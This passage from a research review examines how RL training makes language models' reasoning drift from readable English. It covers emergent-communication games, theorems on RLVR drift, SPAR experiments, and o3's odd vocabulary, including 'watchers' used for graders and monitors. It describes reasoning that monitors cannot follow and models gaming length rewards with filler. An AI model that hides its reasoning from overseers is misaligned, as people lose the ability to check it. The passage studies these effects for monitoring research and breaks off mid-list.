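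Software can estimate the other two types of drift by computing how probable a message is under a language model, with or without the picture, but detecting pragmatic drift requires people. Lazaridou and colleagues isolated pragmatic drift with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target picture. When training changed only the speaker's rule for choosing, the agent listener was right 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training also adjusted both agents' vision networks, the agent listener's accuracy rose to 96% and the humans' fell to 88%. The fall was small, but inspecting the text would not have revealed it, because every message was still a true sentence written by a person.

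Success with people fell much more when the reward could change the wording itself. A speaker that had only learned to write captions succeeded 77% of the time with an agent listener and 78% with people. After reward training, it succeeded 82% of the time with the agent listener but only 62% with people. Adding a KL penalty raised success with people to 69%. The best trained speaker reached 86% with people. It drew 20 captions from a frozen captioning model and used the reward only to learn which one to send. This approach works only if at least one of the sampled captions is suitable.

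### More tasks for the same words

Jacob and colleagues counter semantic drift by having one receiver serve several senders with different tasks. In the game with two buttons, they add a second task with the opposite reward, blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own sender, and both senders start with the same habits.

Suppose both senders start by sending "push blue" for a triangle 80% of the time. This is a misuse of English in the original task, which pushes the receiver to reverse the words, but correct English in the opposite task, which pushes the receiver the other way. At the start, the two pushes cancel. The receiver follows English more than half the time, so each sender earns more by using English for its own task. As the senders shift toward English, both begin to strengthen the receiver's English. Jacob and colleagues prove that a receiver that starts above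 one half never drifts to the reverse code, however badly the senders begin. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each.

They then tried the idea in a strategy game where an instructor picks written orders and an executor moves the units. Both agents first learned to imitate human players, then trained together with PPO, with a reward for winning. To keep the wording fixed, the instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human orders, so only their meanings could drift.

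| Executor's training | Win rate with its own instructor | Win rate with an instructor that only imitated people |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the game | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Executors trained on three versions did better with both kinds of instructor. The gap between the columns also widened with longer training. This is imperfect evidence of drift, because an instructor that only imitates people may also choose weaker strategies. A more direct measure is how often the executor built a different unit from the one an order named. Summed over the types of unit, these error probabilities were 2.98 for executors trained on one version of the game and 1.98 for those trained on three, so multitask training reduced drift by about a third by this measure.

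The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of most words. Spearmen were slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built a spearman when told to build a swordman tended to win more, and training reinforced the mistake. A slight advantage was enough to set the direction of change, as with the verbal tic in the previous section.

### Teachers and students

Seeded iterated learning interrupts drift by having a model repeatedly relearn its language from examples. The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, applied it to the French–English–German game in a cycle:

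1. Copy the current sender and receiver, and call the copies teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a few thousand steps.
3. Have the teacher sender translate captions, and train the original sender, the student, to imitate them for a few hundred steps.
4. Let the student's receiver adjust to the student's English, then start again.

The short imitation phase is important because a student with little time to learn tends to pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's English and miss its oddities. Lu and colleagues found that the student's messages were usually more probable under a language model than its teacher's.

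In their version of the game, ordinary joint training raised German BLEU from 15.7 to 27.1 but lowered English BLEU from 29.4 to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised German to 28.3 and left English at 29.4. When they stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate immediately. The pressure to drift therefore lasts as long as the reward training does, even if the agents' English is good when that training starts.

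Even with this method, the trained sender still produced some nonsense, such as "the datawall of the datad" in its translation of a caption about a man climbing a rock wall. Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare translations from the trained sender and the original one. Those who could see the French tended to prefer the trained sender's translations, and those who saw only the English tended to prefer the original's, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

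A simpler alternative, supervised self-play, continues to train on human text alongside the task. When the two were well balanced, it nearly matched seeded iterated learning, scoring 27.4 for German and 29.7 for English. But Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that in longer runs, the English produced by supervised self-play collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Around the same point, the gradients from the task and from the human text began to point in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but gave lower probability to human-written sentences. Training its teachers on human text as well as the task also avoided the collapse and gave the highest English scores, though supervised self-play still modelled human sentences slightly better.

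### Large models with a partner

Recent experiments with large language models mostly keep the parameters fixed and study what happens within a conversation, as the model reads its own earlier exchanges. They therefore test whether partners can invent a code, but not whether gradient updates would lead them to invent one.

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly soon shorten the description and then stick to the shorter version. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found that off-the-shelf large models of the mid-2020s did not. They took examples of people shortening references from 2,000 television scripts and trained models to prefer the shorter versions. Over the course of a game with repeated items, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26%, a kind of change that brings a model closer to human usage.

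By 2026, stronger models could move much further from English without any retraining. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired agents to treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One agent saw the symptoms, the other had the treatment manual, and every character they exchanged used up time. The agents ran on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. When they could exchange 2,000 characters a round, they kept to English and nearly always succeeded. Many abandoned English when the limit was 150 characters and they could agree on conventions in a free discussion between rounds. One pair wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for a gentle tone near all six faces of the cube, lasting 12 seconds and starting from the left.

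Average perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model trained on English, rose from about 320 in the easiest setting to about 1,700 in the one that produced these codes. Ordinary abbreviations also raise perplexity, but the codes had some grammar of their own, and agents could often write and read new combinations. Pairs on the tight budget generally failed without the discussions, and failed in most runs even with them.

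In the signalling game, English gets as much reward as any other code, so whether agents keep it depends on where they start and how they learn. A penalty for each character makes English the worse option, so the agents had a reason to abandon it even though nobody rewarded them for being hard to read. The codes were still arbitrary, since different runs of the same model produced different ones. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports similar variety between training runs when a single model's reasoning drifts.

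Other agents could also learn the codes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and some sent a symbol back with a question mark to ask what it meant. With a newcomer, the success rate of one GPT 5.4 code rose from 85% to 97%, while that of one Opus code fell from 94% to 55%. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model that never invented a code in these tests, learned some of Sonnet's codes.

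Much of the argument about partners trained together on a shared reward still relies on the small-model studies. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that such training could make agents' messages unreadable to people, and cites Lee and colleagues' translation game as its example of drift from natural language.

The conventions agents develop also depend on who their partner is. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people played a signalling game with an artificial language for 27 pictures, and language models learned the same language. According to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs of a person and a model arrived at conventions closer to human ones.

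Another approach tests whether agents use words the same way, without trying to keep their language close to English. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), agents apply their terms to the same events, and a term passes only if their disagreement about it stays below a set limit. Agents then reason only with terms that have passed, and repeat the test later to detect drift. This cut disagreement by 72 to 96% in simulations and by 51% in fine-tuned language models. However, passing the test does not guarantee that agents use a word as people do, since two agents that both used "punk" to mean "child" would pass.

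## Why reasoning that is not scored can drift from human language

When a check covers only the final answer, the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought and y for the answer. The probability that the policy answers correctly is

P(correct y | x) = sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(correct y | x, z)

Training can raise this sum by making the model write useful reasoning more often, or by making the right answer more likely after reasoning the model already writes. If reasoning in plain English leads to the right answer as often as reasoning in clipped phrases with an odd word for "remainder", the choice between them is a free feature.

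A model that relies on its reasoning would still lose reward if it wrote random strings. But while the agents in the previous section had to be understood by a partner, the model is the only reader that has to use its reasoning. The same parameters write and read the text, so the way the model uses a word and the way it interprets that word can change together.

An answer check does not measure which language the reasoning is in. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes training multilingual models with GRPO on mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The reasoning tended to revert to the language that had dominated the model's original training, whatever the language of the prompt. A number is the same in Korean and English, so the check could not keep the reasoning in Korean. If the model also reasons better in its dominant language, the reward would favour the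 switch.

### Three theorems about drift

Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University turn the argument about unscored reasoning into mathematics in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a preprint from October 2026. They define a model's language drift as

drift = average over prompts of KL(people‖model)

Both distributions cover the whole response, reasoning and answer together. Nobody can compute this number because nobody knows how likely people are to write a given text. It serves as a fixed reference point in the proofs.

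With the human distribution first in the divergence, a model that wrote like people half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because everything people write would keep half its probability. A model that wrote perfect English but could never produce one sentence that people occasionally write would have infinite drift. The definition therefore measures how much human behaviour the model has lost, not how strange its text looks. Sullivan and Koller compare it to a measure of forgetting.

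They set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the average reward never falls from one model to the next, and as an SFT run if the cross-entropy loss on the example texts never rises.

**RLVR permits unlimited drift.** Suppose a policy always responds to each prompt with the reasoning that people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. This policy earns the highest possible reward. A mixture that uses the starting model 1% of the time and this policy otherwise earns a weighted average of their rewards. That average is no lower than the starting model's reward, so moving to the mixture counts as an RLVR run. Nearly every text that people write then loses 99% of its probability, which adds about 4.6 nats of drift. Using the starting model only 0.1% of the time raises the increase to 6.9 nats, and the drift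 grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) limits drift.** A model that gave almost no probability to its example texts would have a very large loss. Since the loss can't rise above its starting value, the model has to stay within some distance of the examples, which are a fixed distance from human text. Together, these distances set a finite limit on drift, however long training lasts.

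That ceiling can be extremely high, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the examples. If each token of a 100-token text were half as likely in the examples as in human writing, the ratio for the whole text would be 2^100, or about 10^30. The proof therefore doesn't show that SFT keeps a model close to human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

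Loosening any finite cap on drift allows a higher reward. The best possible policy always gives the right answer. It never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite. The best model under a finite cap therefore earns less reward than this policy, and mixing in a little of the policy would raise the model's reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because the model was already the best one within it.

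### What the theorems leave open

In the proof about unlimited drift, a training run can jump straight from the starting model to a policy that writes the reasoning people are least likely to write. Real updates cannot do this, because they reinforce only text that the model has sampled. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but does not by itself cause it. They also cite evidence against drift from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

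The theorem about capping drift has a more basic problem, which arises even if the reasoning stays in ordinary English. Suppose people answer a type of question correctly 90% of the time, and a model learns to write exactly the solutions people write, but writes correct ones more often. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14 nats. The drift rises to 0.37 nats at one mistake in a thousand and 1.06 nats at one in a million. It tends to infinity as the error rate approaches zero, even though a person could have written every one of the solutions.

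In this example, 99% accuracy requires very little drift. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off between accuracy and drift is in practice, and that it probably depends on the task.

They reply to the objection about ordinary English by counting a change in the answers as language drift even when the reasoning stays the same. They also point to tasks that people mostly fail, where human text is largely wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model learned to answer such tasks correctly while its reasoning barely changed, it would be writing wrong reasoning followed by right answers, and the words in that reasoning could no longer mean what they used to.

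This shows that the reasoning has to change in some way on such tasks, but not that it has to become harder to read. Mathematicians can follow proofs that they would never have found. If a model wrote such a proof in plain English, the proof would be legible even though it would count as a large drift by Sullivan and Koller's definition, since people hardly ever write such proofs.

The theorems also leave out the KL penalty. Suppose a policy always wrote the same 200-token text, and the reference model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence would be 921 nats, so at β = 0.001 the penalty would subtract 0.92 from a maximum reward of 1. A penalty can therefore discourage very strange reasoning, though it does much less to stop a model from settling on one common way of writing.

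Much actual training also leaves out the penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn. Regularisation has since returned with large-scale tool use, but it now mostly limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the rollouts, rather than from a reference model.

Two experiments differ on whether constraining the language of reasoning hurts performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's work on R1, where a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but hurt performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone drove language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy. Both results are compatible with the theorem, which only guarantees that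 some tradeoff exists as reward approaches its maximum. The second suggests that the tradeoff can be too small to notice. As Sullivan and Koller point out, switching languages is also a doubtful example of drift, because bilingual people do it too.

### An experiment with school mathematics

The theorems don't establish when drift will happen, but Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that it depends on whether the task is new to the model. Training can leave most of the model's wording unchanged if sharpening is enough to solve the task. For a new task, training has to find behaviour outside the model's existing habits, and new wording may appear as a side effect.

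They tested this on three base models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They chose weak models so that these problems, which are easy for current large models, would be hard. They trained each model five times with SFT on worked solutions and five times with RLVR using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a different random seed for each run.

| Model | Before training, first answer correct | Before training, last answer correct | After RLVR | After SFT |
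|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The untrained models have two columns because they didn't stop after answering. They went on to invent and answer new questions, and the check covered only the last answer. A correct first answer shows that the model could already solve the problem and only had to learn to stop. The two columns count separate cases, so their sum shows that Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and learning to stop accounts for around two-thirds of its gain from RLVR. Llama went from a combined 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign of new behaviour.

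That inference is uncertain, because a model that solves 8% of problems on one attempt might solve far more of them in a hundred attempts, and making those rare successes frequent would also be sharpening. Measuring pass@k would have helped settle this, but the experiment used only single attempts.

Sullivan and Koller estimated drift by measuring legibility. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and gave the partial text, without the question, to three small instruction-trained models. These models had to guess the answer that the original model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. They should succeed more often when the reasoning is easier to follow.

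The table below gives the difference between RLVR and SFT, summarised as the area under the curve across the cut points. Negative numbers mean the reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow. The comparisons at similar accuracy use earlier or later saved copies of the models, chosen so that the two scored about the same.

| Model | Outside readers | Outside readers, similar accuracy | Other runs as readers | Other runs as readers, similar accuracy |
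|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 | +0.39 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. RLVR made reasoning less legible than SFT did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen, which mostly needed to learn to stop generating. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it solved so few problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

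In the last two columns, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were worse at following one another than the SFT runs. This suggests that each run drifted in its own direction, so a second model trained on the same data may be of limited use for monitoring the first. Qwen's runs, however, were much better at following one another after RLVR.

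The drifted text is readable but odd. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that the dog itself cost $100, applied the discount to the dog, and then gave the correct price of $70 for the grooming. In another problem, it calculated the number of jewels a girl has as "2 - 25 = 23", and 23 is also the correct answer. A Gemma model wrote that the first 15 minutes of a traffic jam "is 30 cars".

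Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models used their reasoning. When they replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem, the probability of the original answer fell in all the trained models.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from one dataset and three models. Only one of them, Qwen, mainly needed sharpening, and it also differs from the other two in size and original training. The reader models had at most about a billion parameters, so they may have failed to follow reasoning that a person would understand. They also had to predict many wrong answers, which is hard even when the English is clear. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The measure can also reflect layout rather than legibility, because an answer is easier to guess when the solution gives its key result halfway through than when it leaves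 it to the last line. The experiment did not test the theorem about capping drift.

### Noise that gets reinforced

Odd wording can survive because there is no pressure to stay legible, but something else has to introduce it. This may happen by accident, since GRPO also gives credit to the mistakes in a successful solution, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out.

On hard problems, a single accident can have a large effect. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. Its advantage is +2.65, while each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38. If a meaningless word happens to appear in the correct rollout, training pushes it up seven times as strongly as it would push it down in a wrong one. Because the upward pushes are rare and large, chance can make a word more common for a while, even if the pushes would cancel in the long run. The model then writes the word more often, so it has more chances to become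 linked to reasoning that works. This may partly explain why new and difficult tasks lead to more drift.

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins an important game in red socks and then wears them to every important game. A comment under the essay quotes a similar observation from Meta's report on CWM, an open model for research on code. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when some successful rollouts contain it. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph claims more broadly that many patterns in chains of thought are leftovers from training that the model doesn't use to reach its answer.

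In late 2025, participants in SPAR, a mentored research programme in AI safety, tried to produce such text on purpose. They describe the results in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. They took two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems under varied conditions.

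Raising the sampling temperature during training rollouts was the most effective way to make the text strange. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to one sensible token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 others. At a temperature of 1.5, the sensible token's probability drops to about 32%. The model then has to concentrate far more probability on its preferred token or learn to continue after nonsense tokens.

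On GSM8K, the SPAR team combined a temperature of 1.5 with a small entropy bonus. In several runs, accuracy rose or held steady while the text filled with code fragments, emoji and characters from several scripts. When they removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense.

In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, nonsense appeared without the bonus. The trained model also wrote some of it when sampled at a temperature of 1, so by then it was a learned habit and not just sampling noise. In one solution about walnut trees, the model wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number" instead of "I need to find the total number".

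The stray tokens did not seem to help the model solve the problem. In nearly every example, the solution steps appeared between them in readable English, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the stray tokens. When the SPAR team asked a model what its strange tokens meant, the model could not refer to them correctly. Some tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds, so the drift in these runs was not entirely arbitrary. Sullivan and Koller, by contrast, inferred that their own runs drifted in separate directions.

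The team also reversed the sign of the KL penalty to reward the model for diverging from its reference model, using coefficients from −0.001 to −0.1. The models often solved the problem correctly in clear English and then added hundreds of repeated symbols, which increased the divergence without disturbing the reasoning that earned the main reward. But at a low sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with a coefficient such as −0.05 often stayed fully legible to the end. Training could reinforce only text the models sampled, and at that temperature they rarely sampled anything odd.

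It is hard to prove whether odd text is useless. 1a3orn suggests deleting it and seeing how much accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall slightly or not at all if the words are accidental leftovers, and a lot if they are part of a more efficient private language. But a model might also do worse because it is not used to reading its own reasoning with pieces missing. The SPAR team suggest a better test, which is to train the original model to imitate the solutions with and without the nonsense and compare the results, but they did not run it. They also think a model might start to use its nonsense during longer training.

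### Pressure to be brief

Reasoning takes computing time, so developers often add a penalty for length. The reward then depends on how long the reasoning is, but not on how readable it is. A model could respond by inventing a compact code, as the agents limited to 150 characters did in the previous section.

The SPAR team tried to bring this about with the 7-billion-parameter model, using the reward

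reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

with lengths in tokens. Missing the target by 500 tokens therefore cost as much as getting the answer wrong. In a short run that mixed targets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model learned to answer in about 270 tokens when the target was 10. It was right 86.5% of the time on those problems, compared with 88.8% for the longer target. With the longer target it sometimes padded its answer by inventing a second problem.

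With longer training, after about 30,000 examples with a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly wrote responses of exactly 50 tokens that contained no useful calculation. When asked how far one runner beats another in a 200-metre race, it stated twice that the result was 14 metres without calculating anything. The correct answer is 56 metres. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed, because in a group of correct answers it turns a length difference of a few tokens into full-sized advantages.

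The team then lowered the targets gradually and stopped penalising responses within 50 tokens of them. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The responses were sparse and not always coherent, though generally readable. The team found no good example in any of these runs of reasoning that was compressed, illegible and still effective. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports a similar limit for length penalties in models of the same family, where accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for what the model could manage.

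Larger models develop something that looks like shorthand. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. As it works through a logic puzzle, the model starts dropping verbs and the spaces after commas, and abbreviating animal names. The abbreviations don't save tokens, since "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when written out in full.

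A code that evolved to save tokens should at least be shorter. The essay concludes that the model is imitating people's hurried notes, which it would have seen in its original training. As further evidence, it cites a Chinese phrase in a chain of thought where one character is replaced by another that sounds the same, a common mistake among people who type Chinese by pronunciation. On this account, the length penalty selected a style that already existed in human text, though that style can still be hard for other people to read.

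Forcing a model to write more than it needs may be riskier for legibility than asking it to write less. A commenter on the SPAR team's report describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to forecast events. The task was too hard for the model and its reasoning kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalised reasoning outside a set length range. With a target of 600 tokens, plus or minus 400, the reasoning stayed normal. A target of 1,000 tokens produced strange, rambling sentences, and 1,600 produced complete nonsense, which appeared sooner at higher temperatures. This is one person's account, and most of the logs no longer exist, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the SPAR models that kept writing filler after finishing their solutions.

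## Unusual language in the reasoning of large models

Large commercial models have also produced reasoning that people struggle to read, although their developers did not intend this. The evidence is uneven because anyone can read the complete chain of thought of an open model such as DeepSeek R1, but OpenAI publishes little of its models' reasoning. Outsiders know that reasoning mostly from excerpts in safety reports.

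### From mixed languages to "marinade"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model released in January 2025, with reward alone and no SFT on worked solutions. The model's reasoning switched between languages, repeated itself and sometimes turned into gibberish. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek began with SFT on readable reasoning and later added a reward for keeping to one language.

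OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, has the strangest vocabulary of any well-known model. Its reasoning often starts in clipped but understandable English and can end in strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. The ratio is so high partly because the word is rare in web text. If it appeared there once in ten million words, a rate 60,000 times as high would be six in every thousand words of reasoning. The unusual words were more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in tests of deception, so the odd scenarios in those tests can't explain them.

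Other words look normal but have changed their meaning. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined copies of a model saved during o3's reward training on capabilities, before any safety training. They counted how often "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as a grader or a monitor. Early copies rarely used these words. Later copies used them more, and more often in the new sense. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to spot the change, because a sentence about a scoreboard doesn't look wrong the way "disclaim disclaim" does. The model also used "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. In their tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

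Some of this vocabulary persisted in later models. METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI models could be dangerous, used reasoning traces to evaluate GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found "marinade" many times in GPT-5's traces and could not determine what the word meant. In other passages, GPT-5 wrote a quotation mark in place of a word. Published excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions".

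The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, from February 2026, reports that Apollo Research found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences. But they were more frequent where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so the rate probably includes both ordinary language switching and some breakdown.

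### Scoring the legibility of 14 models

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave GPQA questions to ten reasoning models: DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He also tested four models he classed as non-reasoning: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned to imitate R1. He removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then read each chain of thought in pieces of about 5,000 characters and scored each piece, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. A score of 3 meant the text was somewhat condensed, and a score above 5 meant it was difficult to monitor.

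Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning but returned to readable text for the final answer. R1-Zero had an average score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Size did not explain the differences. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Legibility fell as the reasoning went on. In one example, R1 began a chemistry problem in plain English but shortly before its answer wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

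The R1 result did not hold up. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, and one of them, Targon, had run the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected a faulty set-up because he had seen badly configured servers make R1 produce what he calls "token soup" in both its reasoning and its answers. He reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three solutions to each, and changed only the hosting company.

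| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No solution from Novita scored above 5. Three scored exactly 5, and GPT-4o's explanations for those mention repetition and complicated chemical notation, which are far from gibberish. The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's server was at fault. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions.

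Jose called the rerun convincing and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that other readers had found that GPT-4o judged legible but hard-to-follow reasoning too harshly. He thinks the results for the Qwen models depend less on the hosting company, but he is not confident. His comparison therefore no longer shows that R1 writes gibberish, and is weak evidence about how common illegible reasoning is.

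### Does the odd text do any work?

Jose also tested whether models use their illegible reasoning. He cut off QwQ's chain of thought where the score first reached 6 and made the model answer from there. Accuracy fell by 53%, and the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, these relative changes would fit an accuracy of about 40% with the full reasoning and 19% with only the legible part.

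The drop doesn't show that the strange words were useful, because cutting the text also removed everything after the first illegible piece, including readable steps and perhaps the point where the model settled on an answer. Stopping early can hurt performance even when the reasoning is readable. Jose repeated the test with 500-character pieces, to lose less readable text within each piece, and got similar results, but this version still ended the reasoning early. A better test would replace the illegible passages with plain English that has the same content, or with filler of the same length, and let the model continue.

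Jose sampled 100 solutions per question from QwQ to test whether illegible reasoning led to correct answers more often. More legible solutions were more often correct on some questions and less often correct on others. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. He concluded that QwQ probably hadn't developed a more powerful language for reasoning.

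A model might do worse if it stopped when its text became strange, yet do just as well if it switched to plain English at that point. Jose and nostalgebraist agree on this distinction, but Jose still finds the first possibility worrying because a model that can use text its monitors can't read is harder to check, even if the text is inefficient.

Jose found that the text was less legible on harder questions, even after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This fits the idea that difficulty encourages drift, but a faulty server could produce the same pattern if errors build up over a long, difficult solution.

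The unusual words in o3's reasoning probably vary in whether they carry information. "Watchers" does, since the model uses it consistently enough for a patient reader to work out the meaning. It is harder to see what information a loop carries, as when an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in one transcript before moving on. The repetition could still help a little, because a model performs more computation with each token it writes, but any other filler might do the same.

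### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about why o3 writes this way and whether other models would do so if developers did not intervene in their reasoning. The theorems by Sullivan and Koller don't resolve this disagreement, because they show only that rewarding the outcome permits drift.

Schoen thinks that such a reward changes the meanings of words by default. His best evidence is from o3's training, where the new senses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" spread while OpenAI was training for capabilities. R1-Zero's garbled, mixed-language reasoning is another case, as is the gibberish that Meta, an unrelated developer, reported in its CWM model. Schoen compares the result to hurried private notes, which can be made of English words and still be unreadable to anyone else. He does not claim that models are inventing an alien language or that drift is hard to prevent.

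On this view, readable models are readable because developers trained them to be. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning early in its training. Anthropic has said that it applied reward directly to the reasoning of Claude models before the 4.5 generation, and later models still learned from the earlier ones' reasoning. Anthropic also accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several recent models in some training episodes. We therefore can't tell from Claude's clear English what happens when nobody rewards clarity.

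nostalgebraist and 1a3orn counter that o3 is unusual. According to nostalgebraist, the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families is far closer to ordinary English than o3's, though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reward training. R1-Zero is especially hard to reconcile with the default view because DeepSeek trained it with a simple recipe and little concern for readability, yet nostalgebraist remembers the result as much more legible than o3. He thinks legibility depends on details such as the text a model learned from before reward training, and that there is little evidence yet about which details matter.

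1a3orn adds that the OpenAI models should not count as separate observations. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its successors partly on o3's reasoning, those models would have inherited its vocabulary. o3 would then be a single unusual case, perhaps caused by a training flaw that a better set-up would remove while also improving performance. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed how the models are related. 1a3orn had also suspected that the odd words were rare, but he accepted that they are very common after others pointed to the word counts. He still thinks the published excerpts were cherry-picked for their weirdness.

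When Schoen gained access to copies of o3 from before safety training, he found that they lacked the extreme loops of "disclaim" and "illusions". He now attributes most of the looping to the later safety training, which included SFT on reasoning about OpenAI's rules. But a pre-safety sample that he posted in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* already contains "overshadow parted illusions", so safety training can't have introduced those words. Comparing copies from before and after also doesn't show which part of safety training caused the loops.

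The finding is a problem for both sides. It suggests that reward training did not produce the most bizarre text, which weakens the popular view of what outcome reward does. It also means that direct training on the reasoning made o3 less legible, so one can't assume that every other developer's intervention made its models clearer. nostalgebraist objects that the default view could become impossible to test if its defenders count illegible models as evidence for it and attribute legible ones to undisclosed interventions.

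The record from o3's training is good evidence that meanings can shift during reward training at a leading company. It comes from one line of models, though, and the broader claim about defaults needs more than that. Several kinds of evidence would help:

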